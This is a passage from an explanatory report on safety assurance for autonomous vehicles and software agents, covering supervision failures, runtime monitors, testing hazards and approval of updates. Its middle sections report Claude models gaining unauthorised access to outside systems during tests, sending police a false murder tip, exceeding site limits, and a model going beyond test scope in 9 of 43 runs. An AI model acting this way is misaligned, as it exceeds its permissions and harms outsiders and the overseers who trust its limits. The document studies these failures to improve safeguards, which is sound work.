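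The software registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not to reduce its severity. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because of possible radar interference. When Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, later recreated the crash on a closed course, a standard version of the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

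That left the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

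The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also described such distraction as a typical effect of automation. Studies of air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring consistently find that people are very poor at watching automated systems for failures. They do worse when failures are rare. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so its operators had little reason to expect trouble on any particular trip. Human supervision therefore tends to get weaker as the agent gets better.

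In the opening example, disabling the emergency brake raises the rate from one pedestrian in 100,000 to one in 10,000. If the operator also misses a third of the dangers because she is looking elsewhere, the rate rises to about one in 3,000. Uber had weakened its automatic braking, assuming the operator would be watching, but it did little to check that she was. It had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one.

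After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor whenever the operator looked away for several seconds. These changes are sensible, but a second operator adds less protection than it might seem. If two operators each looked away a third of the time, independently, both would be looking away a ninth of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the same long, uneventful road bores them both.

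Drivers who use hands-free partial automation still have to watch the road. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board reported on fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in which cars using such systems hit stationary vehicles (NTSB, 2026).

A person who approves a software agent's actions has much the same problem. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the person reviews 200 a day, they will see a harmful one about once a working week, after hundreds of harmless ones. Supervision is more likely to work in a short test with a well-briefed team, such as the XQ-58A flight.

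### A fallback that made things worse

Operators of driverless taxis employ remote staff to help vehicles in difficult situations, but even attentive staff can respond too late. After investigating these operations, US senator Edward Markey complained to the federal regulator that companies' policies, standards and qualifications for such staff "vary widely" (Markey (2026)).

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used an investigation that Cruise had commissioned to work out what happened next:

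| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, and braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
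| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find the taxi already moving |
| 5.8 | A wheel-slip check triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The taxi pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. This is reasonable after a light side impact, since a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in its recall notice that the software had misclassified the collision and tried to pull over "rather than remaining stationary". The investigators found that no hardware or software had failed, which was also true of the accidents that led Leveson and Thomas to develop STPA.

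Koopman points out that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition requires only a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. He argues that the taxi should at least have needed permission from the remote staff before moving again. A simple comparison supports him. Suppose waiting in the lane for ten seconds carries a one in 10,000 chance of another serious collision, and that moving would do about as much harm if someone were trapped. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 10,000. The software had correctly identified a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, so the chance was far higher.

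The remote staff saw a short video of the pedestrian on the taxi's bonnet and heard the bumps, but their supervision failed because the taxi could move without them.

The crude check on the wheels was the safeguard that helped most. The trapped pedestrian's body made one wheel spin, and the software responded by stopping the taxi, which might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check tested only whether the car was moving as it should, so it did not need to recognise a pedestrian. Engineers can include simple checks like this for situations that nobody has planned for, although this one did not begin to stop the car until four seconds after the dragging started.

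One Cruise crash shows that a fallback such as pulling over can itself be hazardous, but it doesn't show how often pulling over did harm across the company's fleet.

### Limits that a vehicle has to recognise

An operating limit also depends on the taxi's ability to detect emergency scenes, because a fire or crash can create one on any street in its operational design domain within minutes.

In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) reported a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had not responded properly to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The regulator called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

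In ISO 21448's terms, the vehicles work as built but do not perform well enough. Developers therefore have to improve what the vehicles recognise, change how they respond or keep them away from emergencies.

The letter shows that the limits failed repeatedly, but it gives no count of incidents or miles from which to calculate a failure rate. It is also consistent with Waymo's low crash rates, because a taxi can block an ambulance without hitting anything. Fischer (2026) adds in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the letter is not a binding rule, names no company and sets no performance standard.

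A bill introduced by Representative Kevin Mullin would let authorities identify areas that driverless vehicles must avoid, instead of leaving this to the vehicles alone. Fischer explains that authorities could issue a "geofence notice" requiring the vehicles to stay out of an area for up to 72 hours. Operators would have two minutes to comply and would have to run an emergency hotline that responds within 30 seconds.

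This would help with vehicles some distance away. But a taxi travelling at 25 mph covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, and somebody has to issue the notice first. The nearest taxis would often reach the scene before the limit took effect, so they would still need to recognise the scene themselves.

### Detecting the unfamiliar

Developers would like a monitor that raises an alarm in any unfamiliar situation, so that they don't have to list every kind in advance. A common method uses the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes an image. Engineers record these numbers for the training images and work out what is normal. In use, the monitor measures how far each new image is from normal:

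d² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

Here x is the list of numbers for the new image, μ is the average such list over the training images, and Σ describes how much each number varies across those images and how the numbers vary together. If the list had only one number, d would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. The monitor raises an alarm when d exceeds a threshold.

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but raises more false alarms. Suppose a taxi's monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. If it checks once a second, it will raise about 180 false alarms an hour. To limit false alarms to one every 100 hours, the operator would have to raise the threshold until only one familiar scene in 360,000 exceeded it. If the distances for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of the same width, the monitor would then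 catch only about 11% of unfamiliar scenes.

Designers can improve on this by combining several checks, although consecutive images tend to produce the same mistakes because they look alike. They can also match the response to the strength of the alarm. Slowing down slightly for a false alarm is much less disruptive than stopping, so the threshold for slowing down can be lower.

A scene's unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign of danger. The monitor might stop a taxi for a harmless parade float but fail to stop it when the driving software is about to misjudge a pedestrian on an ordinary street.

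For software agents, a monitor can look for unusual patterns of behaviour. Marín and Chaudhary propose comparing an agent's recent actions with its normal ones by calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of recent actions that are of type i, and qᵢ is the usual share. D is zero when the two patterns match. Suppose an agent normally spends 70% of its actions reading files, 25% writing them and 5% deleting them. In an ordinary week of 72%, 24% and 4%, D is about 0.002. If the shares change to 50%, 25% and 25%, D rises to about 0.23, which would trigger an alarm set at a threshold of 0.05.

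The alarm would show only that the agent was deleting more, which might be what the customer wanted. A single disastrous deletion among thousands of actions would hardly change D. The monitor can also be too slow. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which agents' performance typically began to decline after about 73 interactions. A monitor that needed 100 actions to measure the recent pattern would often respond only after the decline had started.

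Marín and Chaudhary also propose an algorithm that learns where to set the threshold. It loses two points for each false alarm and one for each missed problem. They describe this as a cautious choice that accepts some false alarms to avoid violations. As written, the scoring does the opposite, because it penalizes a false alarm more than a missed problem.

### What one large search found

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, in transcripts that the first search had left out.

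Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, identified all four known incidents again, and found no others as severe.

This is encouraging, but four cases are too few to establish a low miss rate. A search with a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents also came from tests built by a single partner, so the search might do worse on other kinds of incidents. The first search missed the fourth incident because nobody had included the right transcripts, so a better detector would not have helped.

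A search done months later also can't prevent harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer monitor that runs during tests. If it detects a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much closer to runtime assurance, except that the monitor is a learned classifier.

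### A safeguard with a good record

Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft up when they are about to hit the ground, shows that an automatic safeguard can work well for years. The US Air Force began fitting it to its F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s it credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. Some of them had passed out and could not have responded to a warning or followed a procedure.

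These saves happened in real emergencies, so they are better evidence than tests on prepared cases, but they do not give a miss rate. Ten saves could come from a system that never fails or from one that also failed to prevent five crashes. To tell the difference, investigators also have to count the crashes the system should have prevented, including any that happened while it was switched off.

Auto GCAS has an easier job than most monitors. The ground does not move, and the aircraft carries a map of it. Flying into the ground is always bad, and rolling level and pulling up is nearly always the right response. The system can also wait until the last moment, because its designers know what an F-16 can do. A driverless taxi's monitor has to track people who may change direction, and the Cruise crash shows that neither stopping nor moving is always safe. The F-16's record therefore strongly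 supports runtime assurance for dangers that engineers can measure and the system can reliably escape, but it gives much less support to monitors that have to predict what a pedestrian will do or judge whether an email is harmful.

### Software agents on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude did more than it should have on real systems. It ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and exceeded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the four break-ins. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

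On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Those 81 days include the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to report it. A quick report matters because a detective could waste days on a false lead or pass over a real one.

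A filter for hacking might well have let the tip through, because submitting a form is normal for a web agent. The mistake was letting the agent submit invented information to a real organisation. A simple rule that allowed the agent to fill in forms but not send them could have prevented this. Anthropic had apparently intended something similar in another case, in which Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission. Such a rule is much more reliable if conventional software enforces it than if the model is only instructed to follow it.

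Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in its internal evaluations, which *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also covers. The response fits the argument for limits well because, if the isolation works, the agent cannot reach outsiders even if the company does not understand its behaviour. But the agent was able to reach outsiders for months because nobody had imposed that limit earlier.

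### Testing as a hazardous operation

Many of these failures happened during tests. Testers often remove safeguards because they interfere with the test or because the testers want to see what the agent can do without them. A test can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use, since the agent is less familiar and fewer safeguards are in place.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

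| Test | What testers removed or left open on purpose | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's car in Tempe | Factory emergency braking, second operator | The remaining operator's attention |
| Cybersecurity tests built by Anthropic's partner | The safeguards on released models | Isolation from the internet, because of a configuration error |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | The safeguards on released models, isolation from the internet | The model did not stay within the intended scope |

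The 9 runs out of 43 give a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. This is not an estimate for ordinary use, where the safeguards would have been on and the tasks different. Staged testing could have helped, because at that rate a team that reviewed its first ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of finding a problem before starting the other 33. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

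A test therefore needs its own hazard analysis, separate from the finished product's. The losses it considers should include harm to people who have no part in the test, such as a pedestrian or the owner of a website. Analysts should list each safeguard that the testers plan to remove and what will replace it. They also need to check what the agent can reach by trying the connections themselves, and decide who can stop the test and how soon someone will review the records. In the partner's tests, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Trying to open a web page from inside the simulation could have shown that this was untrue.

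The XQ-58A team did this kind of analysis before flying, but at the time of the crash Uber's self-driving division had no corporate safety plan, safety department or dedicated safety manager. Arizona required almost nothing of companies that tested with a person in the car. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing self-driving systems on public roads to submit safety self-assessments. NHTSA (2020) discusses this proposal in its reply.

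Stricter isolation makes tests less realistic. A copy of a website may behave differently from the original, and an agent may recognise it as a copy. Testers who never allow live access could learn about some failures only from customers. They can reduce this problem by testing first on copies, then on live sites whose owners have agreed, with software that holds every submission until a person has read it. This takes longer, but the people exposed to the risk have accepted it.

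### Rates that would settle the question

Operators would have to publish how often each safeguard acts and how often it fails to show whether people need to understand the agent itself. They could report interventions, false alarms and misses per 1,000 hours of driving for self-driving taxis and per million tasks for software agents. They should report figures for human supervisors separately from those for software, including how long remote staff take to respond.

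Interventions and false alarms are easy to count, but misses are not, because they raise no alarm. Reviewers have to look for them in a random sample of cases that the monitor let through. Suppose a monitor blocks 400 actions in a million tasks, and reviewers agree with 300 of the blocks. They examine 10,000 of the other tasks and find two harmful actions. This suggests about 200 misses per million tasks, so the monitor caught about 300 of 500 harmful actions, or 60%. Because the sample contains only two misses, the true figure could be anywhere from about 29% to 93%. The reviewers would need a sample perhaps ten times as large to get a useful estimate.

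Operators can measure more directly how well human supervisors catch problems by inserting known problems into their work. A company could mix harmless copies of dangerous actions into the proposals that its staff approve, and count how many they stop. Uber could have staged hazards for its safety drivers on a closed track after an hour of uneventful driving. Such checks would also give supervisors a reason to stay alert. Operators should repeat them as the agent improves, since people who caught nine in ten problems when problems came daily may catch far fewer when problems come once a year.

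## Can an approval survive retraining and updates?

The failure rates an operator measures for an agent and its safeguards apply only to the versions in use at the time. Those versions seldom last long, because developers retrain agents to fix mistakes and suppliers replace the models that agents depend on. Aviation regulators want every new version to go through safety assurance again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve some changes in advance, which is faster but requires the manufacturer to predict what the changes will do.

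### Why an approval covers one configuration

An approval covers specific hardware, code and settings and, for a learned agent, specific weights. When engineers change conventional software, they can usually trace which functions the change affects and retest those. They can't isolate the effects of retraining in this way, because a network uses the same weights in many different situations.

A toy example shows how fixing one fault can create another. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian when

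0.6 × upright shape + 0.4 × movement > 0.5

where both inputs range from 0 to 1. It misses people walking in fog, so the developers retrain it on foggy images, which changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6.

| Pedestrian | Shape | Movement | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking in fog | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 (missed) | 0.56 (detected) |
| Standing still in clear weather | 1 | 0 | 0.60 (detected) | 0.40 (missed) |

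The developers could have avoided this error by including clear-weather images in the retraining. But a real network has millions of weights, and developers can't include every situation that a change might affect.

What an authority can examine depends on when the weights change:

| Type of model | When its weights change | What the authority can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Never after release | The exact model in use |
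| Periodically updated | When the developer releases a new version | Each version, or the developer's plan for producing them |
| Continually learning | During use | The learning process and the limits on it |

Even a frozen model's approval can go out of date if the model's surroundings change. The FAA would deal with this through the monitoring it already requires for aircraft in service.

### Systems that learn in use

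A controller that adjusts its weights ten times a second goes through 36,000 versions in an hour's flight, and nobody can test each one before it flies. The FAA also worries that such a system could learn something false, or true only in the conditions it has just experienced, and then perform below the level that engineers originally approved. The agency thinks these systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

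How hard the problem is depends on what the system can change. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, sort adaptations by their effect on safety:

| Type | What the system can change | Example for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that affects safety functions | It learns which greeting customers prefer |
| I | It chooses among settings that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions | It chooses between two approved speeds |
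| II | It chooses among settings that are safe only in certain conditions, and checks the conditions first | It uses the higher speed only on dry ground |
| III | It creates settings that nobody could show to be safe in advance | It learns a new way of braking |

The robot examples are illustrative. Engineers can approve the first three types before release, but for Type II they must also verify the check on conditions. Type III needs a safety assessment while the system is running. Diemert and Weber add that the software that makes the changes can fail, so it needs a hazard analysis too.

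### NASA's adaptive F-15

In the 2000s, NASA flew neural networks that learned in flight on a modified F-15. NASA wanted them to help pilots control a damaged aircraft, since engineers cannot write a control program for every kind of damage. In an early set of flights, the network estimated how the aircraft's response differed from its stored aerodynamic model. The team recorded these estimates but did not let them affect the controls.

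In the next version, the network did affect the controls. A conventional controller compared the aircraft's motion with the motion the pilot's commands should have produced. The network added corrections to the controller's commands and adjusted its weights during flight to reduce the remaining error.

Several safeguards limited the network. The structure of the conventional controller stayed fixed, and the learning rule pulled the network's weights back towards zero to keep them from growing indefinitely. Other software restricted the network's corrections and could switch the experiment off. The pilot could also return to the aircraft's ordinary controls.

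In 2007, NASA's John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported on one test that simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the movable surfaces at the tail. Pilots flew in formation with and without the network. Adaptation generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but it also came with a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other.

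The flights show that a team can safely test a controller that learns in use if the team limits the controller's authority and keeps a conventional backup. They also show that adaptation can improve one part of an aircraft's behaviour while another part gets worse. NASA chose the failure in advance and used test pilots who were ready to take over, so the flights do not show that such a controller could be certified for airliners.

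### Approving changes in advance

Medical device manufacturers normally need new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety. A predetermined change control plan lets them get permission for specific changes when the FDA first reviews the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into three parts.

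An earlier version of the guidance describes hypothetical software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the figures below are invented, as are the risks.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | For the patient monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes and the performance they should achieve | Retrain on more patients to reduce false alarms |
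| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity must be no more than 2 percentage points below the original 90% |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control the risks | Staff may trust the alarm more, but it could get worse for patients with a rare condition, so test them separately |

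Sensitivity is the share of unstable patients that the software detects. Suppose the retrained version detects 905 of 1,000 such patients. Its sensitivity is 90.5%, with a 95% interval of about 88.7% to 92.3%. The whole interval is above the 88% limit, so the version passes. If it had detected 181 of 200, its sensitivity would be the same, but the interval would start at about 86.4% and it would fail. The manufacturer therefore can't make it easier for an update to pass by running a smaller test.

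The example compares each update with the original device instead of the previous version. If each update were instead allowed to lose 2 points relative to the last, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 80% without any of them failing.

If the update passes, the manufacturer can release it, document the change and tell users. If it fails or the manufacturer departs from the protocol, the plan does not authorise the change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm summary (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new submission.

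The system's weakness is that the FDA doesn't have to examine each update before patients rely on it. Safety then depends on the tests in the plan and on the manufacturer carrying them out honestly. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep test data away from the people who train the model and prevent repeated use of the same test data from biasing the results. It can also take legal action against a manufacturer that doesn't follow its plan.

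A change control plan can in principle cover automatic updates and continuous learning. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what automatic updates can change. In November 2024, an FDA official said that the agency had authorised change control plans but no device that adapts in use, according to Healthcare Dive.

### When the agent can do more than before

In another version of the example, the manufacturer retrains the patient monitor and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan has no method for testing predictions, so the FDA would require a new submission. Similarly, a plan that allows software for analysing skin lesions to run on more smartphone models would not allow the manufacturer to switch to a thermal camera or offer the software directly to patients.

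These restrictions keep the plan manageable but make it a poor fit for a software agent whose powers are growing. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all within the device's intended use. A retailer could write such a plan for retraining a refund agent to make fewer mistakes, but not for connecting the agent to whatever tools its staff might want next year.

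Adding one tool can create many new hazards. An agent with 10 tools can call two different tools in sequence in 90 ways, and an eleventh tool adds 20 more. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email may be acceptable alone, but together they can leak the records.

An agent can also gain abilities without gaining tools. A better model might use the same command line to get around a restriction that its predecessor never got past. The manufacturer of the patient monitor needed permission to advertise the monitor's new ability, but an agent could use a new ability before anyone noticed it. A change control plan for agents would therefore need a fixed list of permitted tools, enforced by conventional software, and tests for dangerous abilities as well as for the planned improvement.

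### Europe's rules for self-evolving machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, addresses gaps in how the older rules covered AI and other new technology. It applies from 20 January 2027. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, its list of high-risk machinery includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Manufacturers will not be able to approve such safety functions themselves and will need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU member state.

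The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that can be foreseen from how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve, according to the compliance company IBF Solutions. The regulation treats a later change as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protection. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A planned update can fall outside this definition but may still need review. Under EU type-examination, one of the routes to approval, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about any change that might affect compliance.

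It is less clear what "self-evolving" means. The term seems to describe a machine that keeps learning, but Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that most machine learning models have fixed parameters once they are in use. Intertek thinks the regulation applies based on what a system can do and not only on when it learns, so a frozen model might also count as self-evolving. Testers would get more work if this interpretation were right. It would also be the safer one for a manufacturer to plan around, since a frozen model can still make dangerous mistakes.

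The German testing company TÜV SÜD has already certified one machine under the regulation, a driverless tractor from the British company Oxa that moves trailers around ports and logistics yards. Browning (2026) reported on 9 December, in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, that the assessment covered cybersecurity and how the tractor perceives its surroundings and avoids collisions. TÜV SÜD says the tractor is the first machine it has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

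Neither Browning nor Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) reports whether the tractor's model is frozen. Business Quarter describes the certificate as evidence about a "specified vehicle configuration" and reports that Oxa's platform includes tools for assessing software releases before deployment. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the model stays fixed between releases. The certification shows that a learned safety function can pass an independent assessment under the new rules, but not that a machine that learns in use can. It also does not establish how much TÜV SÜD would need to reassess when Oxa retrains the model.

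### Testing an update

Developers can look for new faults in several ways, whatever the regulator requires. One is regression testing, in which they rerun the old tests on the new version, including a test for every fault they have fixed before. They should compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version passes 9,900 of 10,000 tests and the new one passes 9,920. The update might have fixed 60 failures and introduced 40 others, some of which could be more dangerous than those it fixed.

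In shadow running, the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one, but only the old version acts. NASA's early F-15 flights used the same idea. Developers can see how the new version responds to real conditions without exposing anyone to its mistakes. But they can't see what its actions would have led to. If the new version of a driverless taxi would have braked earlier, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have reacted.

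A staged rollout shows the consequences of an update but carries some risk. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a day and fails on 100 of them. The developer gives the new version 1% of the tasks for ten days and will withdraw it if it fails at least 16 times. If the new version fails at the same rate as the old one, it should fail about 10 times, and the developer has a 5% chance of withdrawing it unnecessarily. If it fails twice as often, the developer has an 84% chance of catching the problem. A developer that released a new version every week would replace each one before its ten-day trial was over.

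Rollback means returning to the previous version. It limits the number of people a bad update can harm, but it does not recover money an agent has already sent. It can also fail if the new version has converted stored data into a form the old one can't read. Developers therefore need to test the rollback before release. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria or a plan for rolling back an update.

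### How much of the old evidence still counts

Suppose an agent has completed 3 million tasks without a serious failure. By the 3/p rule, its serious failure rate is below one in a million with 95% confidence. The developer then retrains it. If the retraining could have changed anything, those 3 million tasks provide almost no evidence about the new version, which would need to complete another 3 million without a serious failure to support the same claim.

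The developer can keep some of the old evidence by finding out how often the two versions act differently:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + c × q

Here c is the share of tasks on which the versions act differently, and q is the new version's failure rate on those tasks. On all other tasks, the new version acts as the old one did, so it cannot add failures.

| What the developer knows | Limit on failures per million tasks |
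|---|---|
| The old version's record | 1 |
| The two versions acted identically on 10,000 replayed tasks | 301 |
| They differ on 1% of tasks, and 300 of the changed actions were all safe | 101 |
| They differ on 1% of tasks, and 30,000 of the changed actions were all safe | 2 |

The second row is the worst case, in which every changed action is a failure. Under that assumption, ten thousand identical results support a claim about 300 times weaker than the original. The last row nearly restores the original claim, but the developer has to replay about 3 million tasks to find 30,000 changed actions. This still saves work, because people need to check only the 30,000. Each limit below the first row combines two results that each have 95% confidence, so the confidence in the total could be as low as 90%.

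Restricting the change by design saves much more testing. Suppose conventional software sends 1% of tasks, such as refunds for one type of product, to the new version and leaves the rest with the old one. The developer then needs only 30,000 successful trials on those refunds to reach the same limit of 2 per million, and does not have to replay the other tasks. The developer must also check that the two versions can't affect each other, for example through shared notes.

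### When a supplier replaces the model

An operator often can't restrict a change in this way. Suppose a retailer's refund agent uses another company's language model, and that company replaces the model. The retailer's instructions, tools and rules stay the same, but every decision now comes from different weights. If the old agent paid the wrong amount on 5 of 500,000 refunds, its error rate was about 1 in 100,000. If the retailer replays 2,000 past cases on the new model and finds no errors, it can claim only that the new error rate is below 150 in 100,000.

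Comparing the two models is also difficult because a language model can give different answers to the same request. The retailer should run the old model twice on the same cases to see how often its answers differ. If the two runs differ on 2% of cases, and the old and new models differ on 3%, much of the apparent change may be chance. The retailer should compare the amounts paid and the accounts credited, since differences in wording rarely matter.

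Suppliers often let customers stay on a dated version of a model for a while. The retailer can use that time to run the new model in shadow and then on a small share of refunds. The retailer's contract should require notice of any change and enough time for these tests. Without notice, the retailer may learn about the new model from customer complaints, and it cannot roll back if the supplier has withdrawn the old one.

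Limits outside the model, such as a retailer's daily cap on refunds enforced by conventional software, still work after the model changes. All of the retailer's evidence for the cap still applies, but most of its evidence about the model's judgement does not. An operator that expects frequent model changes should therefore rely more on such limits and less on the agent's past record.

### Records that would settle the question

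Regulators could find out whether approving changes in advance is safe by keeping a public record of updates. For each one, the manufacturer would report what it changed, what it predicted, which tests it ran and whether it later rolled the update back. It would also report serious failures over the next six months. To check whether the update had caused a failure, investigators could replay the case on the old version. If the old version handled it correctly several times, the update would be the likely cause.

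The FDA could start with devices that have change control plans, since their manufacturers already have to document updates. Makers of driverless vehicles, who will have to report safety events under the new UN regulation, could add the software version to each report.

Suppose 6 of 300 updates made under change control plans introduced a serious failure, a rate of 2% with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. To judge the plans, regulators would also need the failure rate for updates that went through a full review. If the true rates were 10% and 2%, regulators would probably detect the difference with about 130 updates of each kind. If the rates were 2% and 1%, they would need more than 2,000 of each, so they would have to combine records from many companies. They would also have to compare similar updates, because manufacturers are likely to use the plans for small changes and save full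 reviews for large ones.
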